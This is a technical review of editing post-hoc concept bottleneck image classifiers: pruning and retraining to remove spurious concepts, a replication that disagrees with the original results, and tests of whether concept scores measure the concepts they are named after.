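Rescaling can also cause new errors. If a photograph of a stove scores 0 for dog, 0.5 for legs and 0.5 for wood, the original output for "table" is 1.0, below the 1.8 for "stove". Rescaling raises the "table" output to 2.0, so the model misclassifies the stove as a table. A test that includes only tables would show the improvement but not this error.

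Pruning a concept's weight for one class also leaves the other classes' weights on that concept unchanged. If "stove" has a weight of −1 on "dog", a dog in the picture still lowers the output for "stove" and so favours "table". A user would have to edit both classes' weights to remove the concept's direct influence on the choice between them.

### The MetaShift experiment

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these rules on MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs by the objects that appear together. Each of their ten scenarios had five classes, one of which differed between training and test images. For example, all the training images of tables might contain dogs, while the test images of tables contained cats. The researchers knew which concept was misleading and removed its weight for the class that differed.

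They compared the edits with fine-tuning the PCBM on images from the test setting, which a user who lacks such images could not do. Accuracy on the shifted class, averaged over the ten scenarios, was as follows:

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and normalized | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Prune-and-normalize achieved 46% of the gain from fine-tuning in the PCBM and about 30% in the hybrid. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected the smaller gain in the hybrid because its residual predictor can still respond to the dog.

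The averages hide large differences between scenarios. These are the results for the PCBM:

| Class | In training images | In test images | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and normalized | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Dog | Cat | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.920 |
| Bed | Cat | Dog | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.940 |
| Table | Dog | Cat | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| Table | Cat | Dog | 0.660 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
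| Table | Books | Dog | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Table | Books | Cat | 0.620 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| Car | Dog | Cat | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.744 | 0.949 |
| Car | Cat | Dog | 0.620 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Cow | Dog | Cat | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.944 |
| Keyboard | Dog | Cat | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.720 | 0.940 |

Plain pruning improved accuracy in five scenarios, lowered it in three and made no difference in two. Most of its average gain comes from one scenario, cars photographed with cats. Prune-and-normalize never lowered accuracy, and its gains ranged from 0 to 22 percentage points. Each scenario has about 50 test images, so a single image changes accuracy by about 2 points, and a small change in any one scenario is weak evidence.

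The advantage of rescaling is also hard to interpret because these figures cover only images of the shifted class, so they would rise even if the edit just made the model predict "table" more often. A fairer control would raise the bias for "table" by the same average amount without pruning anything. If that worked equally well, little of the improvement would come from removing the dog concept.

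The descriptions of the experiment also disagree on several details, which makes it difficult to repeat exactly.

| Detail | Main text or general training details | Appendix on the editing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
| Training images per class | 50 | 100 |
| Penalty strength | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Test images in the dog example | Tables without a dog | Tables with a cat |
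| Average accuracy after pruning | 0.686 | 0.677, from the ten results |

The last difference reduces plain pruning's gain from about 3 points to 2. It doesn't affect prune-and-normalize, whose ten results do average 0.750.

### Letting people choose what to prune

In practice, nobody may know which concept is spurious. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteer machine-learning practitioners and researchers to edit models in nine MetaShift scenarios. The models used a CLIP backbone and text concepts from ConceptNet. For each scenario, the volunteers saw the five classes, the name of the shifted class, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. They were told to remove concepts that might prevent the model from working well in the real world. They didn't know what the training images had in common, and they learned how their edits affected accuracy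 only after finishing all nine scenarios.

On average, the volunteers removed 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34 seconds. The researchers compared the volunteers' choices with random and greedy pruning, each removing the same number of concepts from the ten. Greedy pruning repeatedly removed whichever concept most improved test accuracy. The first two rows below are the published averages, and the third averages the published results for all five classes.

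| Accuracy | Unedited | Random pruning | User pruning | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, shifted class | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| PCBM-h, shifted class | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |
| PCBM, all five classes | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.799 |

The comparison with random pruning is the strongest evidence for global editing. Removing the same number of concepts at random slightly lowered accuracy, which shows that the volunteers' choices mattered. Each of the 30 volunteers improved the models on average, and 8 improved all nine models.

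The third row shows that false positives were not a serious problem. If accuracy rises by 0.099 on one of five equally common classes and stays the same on the rest, overall accuracy rises by about 0.02. It actually rose by 0.019, so average accuracy on the other classes stayed almost the same. Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on the shifted class but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The claim that users achieved half the gain from fine-tuning is therefore true only of the shifted class, since their edits did better than fine-tuning over all five classes.

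The gains again varied widely. User pruning raised the PCBM's accuracy from 0.520 to 0.787 for keyboards that had always appeared with cats, but only from 0.580 to 0.607 for paintings that had appeared with lamps. Cat-related concepts are easier to spot as spurious in a list for "keyboard" than lamp-related concepts are in a list for "painting", because a person might reasonably associate lamps with paintings.

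PCBM-h gained nearly as much as the PCBM in this study (0.094 against 0.099), although it had gained much less in the first experiment. The residual therefore doesn't always undo an edit. The two experiments used different backbones and concept banks, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

### Why the replication disagrees

When Midavaine and colleagues repeated both experiments in 2024, neither edit worked.

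| Experiment | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious concept | 0.8637 | 0.8639 after pruning; 0.8638 after prune-and-normalize |
| User study | 0.822 | 0.733 by users; 0.741 at random; 0.747 by greedy pruning |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues link to the replication from their own code page and describe it as very detailed.

The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Midavaine and colleagues report "PCBM accuracy" without specifying the classes, but their figures are probably overall accuracies. In their user study, the unedited model scored 0.822, which is close to the original overall accuracy of 0.803 and far from the original 0.620 for the shifted class. In the other experiment, 0.8637 is close to the overall accuracy that a later group obtained on six MetaShift scenarios.

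The replication probably used a different backbone too. The instructions for its code, which dgcnz posted as *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, specify a CLIP ResNet50, six scenarios and one random seed for the experiment on known spurious concepts. The original experiment used ten scenarios and a network trained on ImageNet.

These differences explain part of the conflict in the first experiment. Averaged over five classes, the original gain of 0.093 from prune-and-normalize would be about 0.019, and the gain from plain pruning about 0.006. But the replication's change of 0.0002 is much smaller, so pruning can hardly have changed the number of correct predictions. Perhaps the CLIP-based models recognised the shifted classes well enough not to rely on the spurious concept. If that concept's weight was already close to zero, pruning had nothing to correct, and the result doesn't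 show that pruning fails when a model does rely on a spurious concept.

The choice of accuracy measure cannot explain the conflict between the original user study and its replication, because overall accuracy also rose in the original, from 0.803 to 0.822, but fell by 0.089 in the replication. If all five classes were equally common and only the shifted class's accuracy changed, that class's accuracy must have fallen by about 45 percentage points in the replication.

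The volunteers' choices probably didn't cause that drop either. Random pruning, which involves no human judgement, lowered accuracy by 0.081 in the replication but by only 0.004 in the original study. Even greedy pruning, which chooses concepts by their effect on accuracy, lowered it by 0.075 in the replication. The models or the editing procedure must have differed in a way that made almost any pruning harmful. One possible difference is whether the remaining weights were rescaled. Removing several large weights without enlarging the others could lower the class's output on every image, whichever concepts were removed. The original description of the user study mentions only pruning, so someone repeating it could easily handle rescaling differently.

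The replication's user-study dataset is not public because of European data protection law, so these explanations are harder to check. For now, the replication shows that the original gains are not robust to changes in the set-up, but not which change matters.

### When pruning destroys a class

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) repeated the pruning experiment on six MetaShift scenarios. They restricted each class to about ten concepts and compared a linear class predictor, with PCBM's elastic-net penalty, to one they call HCBM, which replaces each concept's weight with a curve derived from boosted decision trees. Such a curve can be flat for low scores, rise steeply around a threshold and then level off.

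Pruning the spurious concepts without retraining lowered the linear model's average accuracy from 0.850 to 0.781, and HCBM's from 0.848 to 0.831. The linear model lost more than 14 points in each of the two bed scenarios but nothing in one of the table scenarios.

The results for one bed scenario show where the loss came from. The test includes images from all five classes, but only the bed images differ from training, showing beds with dogs instead of cats.

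| Model | Bed | Airplane | Car | Cow | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, before pruning | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Linear, after pruning | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| HCBM, before pruning | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| HCBM, after pruning | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

After "cat" was pruned from the linear model, it no longer recognised any beds. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the model had relied entirely on the shortcut. But the test images of beds contained dogs instead of cats, and the model had recognised 78% of them before pruning. If the "cat" score had responded only to cats, it would have contributed little on these images, so pruning it would have had little effect.

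The "cat" score must therefore also have been fairly high for beds with dogs. One possible reason is that CLIP's vector for "cat" also responds to dogs or to indoor scenes. Another is that editing a weight can leave the bias wrong. Bénard and colleagues map each concept's scores to between 0 and 1, so even an ordinary image has a positive "cat" score, and pruning lowers the output for "bed" without adjusting the bias.

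A user can tell the two explanations apart by adding the pruned weight times the concept's average score to the class's bias. If accuracy on beds recovers, the wrong bias caused most of the drop. If it stays near zero, the remaining concepts don't distinguish beds from the other classes.

The two class predictors receive the same concept scores but differ in how much each class depends on the pruned concept, so HCBM's better result doesn't mean that its scores measure the concepts more faithfully. A linear model with ten concepts may put much of its weight on one of them. Bénard and colleagues also cite the replication's finding that a PCBM for CIFAR-10 had about 50 nonzero weights per class. In a model like that, each concept has less influence, and removing one may change almost nothing. Sparse models are easier to read because each class depends on fewer concepts, but this also means a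 single edit can do more damage.

Pruning can lower accuracy even when no cue has changed. On CIFAR-10, Bénard and colleagues removed concepts that were clearly irrelevant to the class they supported, such as "fender" for dogs. Removing 13 such concepts from the linear model lowered its accuracy from 0.964 to 0.851. HCBM had only 5, and removing them lowered its accuracy from 0.962 to 0.951. A concept's score can help to recognise a class even when its name seems irrelevant, so a user who prunes by name may delete useful information.

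### How a cue survives pruning

Pruning one concept also doesn't remove everything associated with it in the embedding, because the vectors for related concepts often overlap.

Suppose a concept bank contains "dog" with the vector $(1, 0)$ and "fur" with the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, both of length 1. Their weights for the class "table" are 2 and 1, respectively. If adding a dog to a photograph moves its embedding by $(1, 0)$, the dog score rises by 1 and the fur score by 0.8. The output for "table" therefore rises by $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.8$.

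| Edit | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "fur" | Effect of adding a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Prune | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Prune-and-normalize | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Cancel | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Pruning leaves part of the cue in place, and rescaling then restores most of it, because the entire weight of "dog" moves to "fur". An explanation of the edited model would no longer mention dogs, but adding a dog to an image would still have 86% of its original effect. Prune-and-normalize works as intended only if the remaining concepts describe the class itself.

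The last row shows that a weight of zero is not necessarily the right target. To cancel the effect completely, the dog weight has to offset what the other concepts pick up. In general, with unit-length vectors $c_i$ and scores $f(x)^\top c_i$, the weight that makes the output insensitive to movement along the dog vector is

$$w_{\text{dog}} = -\sum_{i \ne \text{dog}} w_i\, c_i^\top c_{\text{dog}} .$$

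This edit is simple to compute, but it assumes that the dog vector points in the direction that a real dog shifts the embedding. A vector that accurately separates images with dogs from images without them may not point that way. The edit would also remove any legitimate information about tables that lies in the same direction.

In PCBM-h, editing the concept weights does not change the residual predictor. If the residual adds another 1.5 to the output when a dog appears, that 1.5 remains even with the cancelling weight. To remove it, the user would have to retrain the residual on images where the cue and the class are not linked, or remove the same direction from the residual's weights.

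### Removing concepts and then retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) identifies the same two problems with removal. The remaining concepts may still carry the cue, and a model that depended heavily on the removed concepts may have too little left to predict from. The paper therefore proposes retraining the model after removal, using a method called CBDebug.

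The main test uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land, but many birds in the test images have the opposite background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst. In a second test, the model has to tell cats from dogs in MetaShift photographs, where the misleading cue is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors.

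Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts in a post-hoc CBM with a CLIP backbone that seemed spurious for the task. The researchers then compared several ways of using this feedback, retraining only the linear class predictor.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% |
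| Removal and reweighted retraining | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone worsened performance on the worst group in both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the post-hoc CBM used too few concepts, roughly 10 to 30, and used the shortcut instead of other useful concepts. Removal slightly improved another model, PIP-Net, which uses about 100 to 200 visual concepts represented by image patches. Their explanation fits the experiment with beds, where a sparse linear model also had little left after pruning.

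Ordinary retraining lets the model replace removed concepts, but some replacements can be new shortcuts. In the Waterbirds model, the top concepts for landbirds originally included "forest" and "tree". After users removed the background concepts, retraining put "bamboo" in the top five. For waterbirds, "water" replaced concepts such as "beach" and "harbor". The users had judged only the concepts the model was using at the time, so other background concepts remained in the bank. Checking the whole bank before retraining would block the obvious replacements, but not bird concepts whose scores also respond to the background.

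### How CBDebug breaks the link

CBDebug addresses the source of the shortcut, the correlation between cue and class in the training data. It uses the concepts that users rejected to find the images in which this correlation holds.

1. Record each training image's scores for the rejected concepts, such as "beach" and "forest".
2. Make a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the scores and the classes.
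3. Train a classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones. If it gives a record the probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, the image receives the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$.
4. Blend some of the low-weight images with pictures of a rejected concept, keeping their class labels.
5. Retrain the class predictor on the resulting images, using the weights.

Suppose there are 100 waterbirds, 90 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 90 of them on land. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real records but only $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$ after shuffling, because half the images show waterbirds and half show water. An ideal classifier would give each of them a weight of $0.25/0.45 \approx 0.56$. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real records and also 25% after shuffling, so each gets a weight of $0.25/0.05 = 5$. The weights add up to $90 \times 0.56 \approx 50$ for waterbirds on water and $10 \times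 5 = 50$ for waterbirds on land. Landbirds balance in the same way, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

The blending in step 4 is meant to keep training stable when a few images have very large weights. A blended image is three-quarters the original photograph and one-quarter a picture of the rejected concept. For example, step 4 might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. The model then trains on bamboo labeled "waterbird", which weakens the link between land and landbirds.

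Most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from reweighting. Adding the blended images lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 55.6% to 51.9% but raised it on MetaShift. The difference between the versions with and without blended images is uncertain because results varied so much between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for CBDebug on Waterbirds. The gain over removal alone is much larger.

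Bénard and colleagues also found that retraining a linear model on Waterbirds using only concepts that describe birds raised accuracy from 0.612 to 0.745 for landbirds on water and from 0.221 to 0.352 for waterbirds on land. When they removed the background concepts without retraining, the linear model scored 0 on both of these unusual combinations and 1 on both usual ones. They describe this as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left, but a model that always predicted the same bird would score 1 on both groups of that bird and 0 on both groups of the other. A perfect background detector would produce the reported scores, which would be strange after the background concepts were removed, so the figures may contain an error.

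### The feedback that an edit depends on

Unlike PCBM's original edits, which need no images, CBDebug requires the training images, though none from the setting where people will use the model. This is often reasonable, since whoever trained the class predictor had those images. A hospital that received only the finished model, however, could prune weights but couldn't use CBDebug.

Results also vary with the choice of concepts. When two people reviewed the same post-hoc CBM, average agreement between their selections was only 51.4% for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift. Agreement was 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net, which showed users image patches instead of words. An image patch often shows whether a score responds to feathers or leaves, which users can't tell from a word such as "green".

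Enouen and Galhotra also used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to pick out spurious text concepts. It removed more concepts than the human users did, and removal alone then lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%, while with CBDebug it rose to 58.3%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading cue, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. The original model owed some of its average accuracy to the shortcut, so a user has to decide whether average or worst-group accuracy matters more.

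CBDebug also treats each rejected concept as undesirable for the whole task, whereas PCBM's pruning works on one class at a time. If a model recognises both beds and cats, "whiskers" is a shortcut for "bed" but a legitimate sign of "cat". A PCBM user can set the concept's weight to zero for "bed" and keep it for "cat", while CBDebug would remove the concept from both.

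## Do the scores measure the concepts they are named after?

Anyone who prunes "dog" from a model, or trusts a diagnosis because it lists "blue-whitish veil", assumes that the score responds to dogs or to veils. Researchers who checked concept scores against labeled images found that many scores do not respond to the concepts they are named after. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic shapes and bird photographs, because few datasets have labels for both classes and concepts.

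### A test with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness for the concept projection, the step that turns embeddings into concept scores. A projection $\pi_\theta$ is faithful if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(f(x)),\,c)\big],$$

where $c$ is the list of true concept labels for image $x$, and $P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of the images that the model has to classify. The loss compares scores with concept labels, so class labels play no part. The average runs over the task's own images, so a vector that works perfectly on the images used to fit it can still be unfaithful.

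Taken literally, the definition requires only the best projection available. If a backbone discards colour, the best available vector for "red" counts as faithful even though it can't detect red, so the size of the remaining error also matters.

To measure that error, the researchers used Elements, the synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Each task image shows one object, such as a red striped square, and the model picks one of 36 classes. They fitted PCBM's concept vectors to four sets of concept images.

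| Concept images | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on task images | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Images from a visually different source | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

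The fixed rule correctly maps true concepts to classes, so an object that is red, striped and square belongs to the class "red striped square". The rule is not fitted to the model's scores, whereas the trained predictor learns whatever weights turn those scores into the right class.

Suppose striped objects score 0.2 for "striped" and 0.8 for "dotted", and dotted objects score the other way round. A trained predictor gives the "dotted" score a positive weight for "red striped square" and classifies every object correctly. The fixed rule assumes each score measures the concept it is named after, so it classifies a red striped square as a red dotted square. A trained predictor can compensate for any such distortion as long as the classes can still be separated by their scores, which is why all four models reach 1.00.

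The concept accuracy of 0.77 in the last row is also worse than it looks. Each object has one colour, one texture and one shape. If the 36 classes are all the possible combinations, there are at least ten concepts, and each image shows three of them. A detector that always predicted "absent" would then be right at least 70% of the time.

That baseline may explain the odd second row, where concept accuracy is only 0.70 but the fixed rule reaches 0.99. The vectors pointed in almost the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the reference vectors. Single objects probably produced lower scores than images full of red objects, so every score fell below the threshold for "present", but the right colour still scored highest. A PCBM uses the scores, not the thresholds, so the fixed rule is the more relevant test.

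### Measuring the shift without concept labels

Most builders have no concept labels for their task images and can't run this test. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the two sets of images:

1. Compute embeddings for the concept images and for the task images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Measure its error $e$ on held-out images and compute $\hat d = 2(1-2e)$.

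If the classifier does no better than chance, $e = 0.5$ and $\hat d = 0$. If it misclassifies one image in ten, $e = 0.1$ and $\hat d = 2(1-0.2) = 1.6$. Perfect separation gives the maximum of 2.

The measure approximates a quantity in a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac12\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda .$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected concept error on the task images, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the concept images. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single projection could achieve on both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible because "striped" means the same thing in both. But one flat boundary in the embedding space may still fail to separate striped from unstriped images in both sets.

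The bound is a weak guarantee. With a concept error of 0.02 on the concept images and $e = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82$ before adding the last two terms, while guessing gives an error of only 0.5. To guarantee a task error below 0.1, $e$ would have to be above 0.46, so the two sets would have to be almost indistinguishable.

It works better for ranking concept sets. Across pairings of the four Elements sets, the correlation between $\hat d$ and the actual difference in concept error was above 0.9. Some pairings match a set with itself, which raises the correlation because both numbers are then close to zero. A second test paired BRODEN with the CUB birds, matching concepts such as "beak" and "bill", and found a correlation above 0.85. That test had only four pairings, and two of them were also self-matches.

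The bird test also fitted the vectors in an unusual way, taking positive images from BRODEN and negatives from CUB to imitate a builder who has no positive examples from the task. A classifier for "beak" can then succeed by telling BRODEN photographs from CUB photographs, and it will tend to find no beaks on any bird in CUB. PCBM avoids this fault because it took both groups from the same annotated dataset, so its errors may be smaller than the ones measured here. Builders who are short of negatives risk introducing the same fault if they add task images.

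A large $\hat d$ can also be harmless. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so a classifier can probably distinguish them from BRODEN photographs by their blur alone. If blur doesn't affect the score for "stripes", the stripes vector may still work.

### Labels from another model

Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM avoid this shift by labeling the task images themselves, with CLIP or with an object detector called Grounding DINO, but the labels contain errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the kind of error matters more than the number. When they randomly flipped 25% of the true labels on Elements, concept accuracy and the fixed rule's accuracy were both still 0.98. Random flips move the average label of striped objects from 1 to 0.75 and that of the others from 0 to 0.25, so striped objects still score higher. Errors that depend on the image do not average out. If a labeler reports "boat" wherever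 it detects water, the projection learns to detect water. The fixed rule's accuracy was only 0.54 with CLIP's labels and 0.04 with Grounding DINO's, barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. The trained predictors were still at least 99% accurate. Grounding DINO rarely recognized the synthetic shapes, which differ from the natural images it was trained on. But on the bird photographs, CLIP, Grounding DINO and a third model, DINOv3, also made errors that correlated with the embeddings.

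### Different concept images, different explanations

Changing the concept images also changes explanations of models for ordinary photographs. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same scene classifier using ADE20k and then Pascal, two image sets within BRODEN. Each explanation was a sparse linear model that predicted the classifier's output from the images' true concept labels. For "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" appeared only with Pascal.

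Some of this comes from what the images contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and a sparse model can't select a concept that rarely appears in its images.

The researchers also fitted two concept activation vectors, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal, for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets. The vectors detected their concepts well in their own datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was −0.02.

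Two vectors with low similarity can still score images similarly if they differ mostly in directions along which the embeddings hardly vary. In the Elements experiment with randomly flipped labels, the learned vectors had an average similarity of only 0.02 to the reference vectors, but concept accuracy was 0.98. A more direct test would be to apply the Pascal vector for "rock" to ADE20k images and measure its AUROC.

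### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the shower" suggests that the model can recognise toilets and showers at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from a ResNet18's embeddings. They measured performance by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common labels comparable.

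| Labels | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| BRODEN concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The classifier scored 43.3% on "bathroom". The top five concepts in an explanation of that class all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to detect than the scene itself.

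Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. This is too strict as a general rule, because several unreliable signs can together identify a class reliably, as symptoms do for a disease. But a weak detector is a warning that the score may not measure the named concept. If a backbone represents bathrooms much better than showers, for example, a vector fitted to shower photographs may mostly detect bathrooms, and would then give a high score to a bathroom with no shower.

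People also find some concepts hard to spot. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present in each image.

| Concepts listed | Share of present concepts found | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

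For the last column, participants chose among four classes, and the interface added up the concept weights for them. Other participants, who saw only example images for each class, chose correctly 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds.

The proposed limit of 32 concepts is based mainly on what participants preferred. When they could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list. The skin model's eight concepts are well within the limit. The 170 everyday concepts and the 112 bird attributes exceed it, unless the class predictor is sparse enough to use only a few per class.

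### Are the listed concepts in the picture?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the PCBM for CUB with a ResNet18. They ranked the concepts for each test image by weight times score and used the bird annotations to check whether the top concept was present. It was present in 49.3% of the images, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

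The ranking may make the scores look worse than they are. A PCBM's scores can be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. If the redstart scores −2 for "white throat" and the weight is −1.5, the contribution is +3. The model would then be correctly using the absence of a white throat, but the test would count it as a mistake. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present in 84.3% of images. This figure may make the scores look better than they are, because a concept that most birds share can rank first without responding to the individual image.

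They also compared each concept's weights across the 200 species with how often annotators saw the concept in each species. The cosine similarities varied widely, and many were negative, including −0.63 for "black eye colour". The comparison is hard to interpret for features that nearly all species have, because the similarity then depends mostly on the concept's average weight, which has no effect on the predictions. Adding the same number to a concept's weights for all classes shifts every class output equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same.

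### Are the scores looking in the right place?

A score for "grey leg" should depend on the leg. The ResNet18's embedding is the average of a grid of feature vectors, one for each position in the image. Averaging is linear, so the embedding's dot product with a concept vector is the average of the dot products at each position. Aysel and colleagues plot these values as a heatmap, which shows how much each position adds to the score.

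CUB includes the centre points of 12 body parts, and the researchers could match 89 of the 112 concepts to one of them. They checked whether the most active region of the heatmap contained the matching point.

| Size of the region, as a share of the image | Top concept by weight × score | Top concept by score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| 25% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| 50% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

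A randomly placed region would contain the point about as often as the first column suggests, so the heatmaps are only slightly better than chance. Ranking by score alone picks concepts that are mostly present and does little better, so absent concepts don't explain the result.

In many of the heatmaps, the active area covered the whole bird. Midavaine and colleagues list the same limitation in their replication, where the map for a concept highlights the entire object instead of the specific part. This suggests that the vector for "grey leg" partly represents species that have grey legs. The evidence is not conclusive, because the feature vector at one position in a late layer draws on a large area around it. A network can therefore store information about the leg at a position over the wing.

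A concept vector can also pick up an object's surroundings. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* by cutting out objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used more than 50 concepts, seven networks and three kinds of background: photographs of places, patchworks of several photographs, and computer-generated scenes.

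The concept vectors often depended on the background, and some worked poorly on roads. Animals mostly appear against vegetation in the concept images, so the animal vector may miss an animal crossing the road, which is dangerous for a self-driving car.

Pasting can also show where the bias comes from. Schwalbe and colleagues refitted the vectors on images with random backgrounds. If a refitted vector works equally well on all backgrounds, the original concept images caused the bias. If it still fails on roads, the backbone probably represents the animal differently there, and better concept images won't fix this. One round of background replacements, tested on one late layer, was enough to give useful results.

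Their vectors classify each position in an image separately to mark where a concept appears, whereas a PCBM scores the whole image. The PCBM is probably at least as sensitive to backgrounds, because its embedding averages the object and everything around it.

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, 2026) proposes separating the image embedding into parts and locating the pixels that belong to each concept. This is meant to keep CLIP from predicting concepts that aren't in the image.

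### Concept quality when a foundation model supplies the labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared models that learn concepts from vision-language models with an ordinary concept bottleneck that learns them from expert labels. All the models used the same concept names, so a larger vocabulary could not make up for poor scores. The tasks were to spot a red pill shape in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3d), to predict the gender of celebrities (CelebA) and to identify bird species (CUB).

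They first checked the labels. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are actually in the image, and recall is the share of concepts in the image that the labeler reports.

| Labeler | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
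| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The labels were worst on Shapes3d, although its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such synthetic images. The same may be true of Elements, so Grounding DINO's near-total failure there probably overstates the problem for photographs.

They then measured how well each finished model predicted the class (F1) and the concepts.

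| Model | Shapes3d: class, concepts | CelebA: class, concepts | CUB: class, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |

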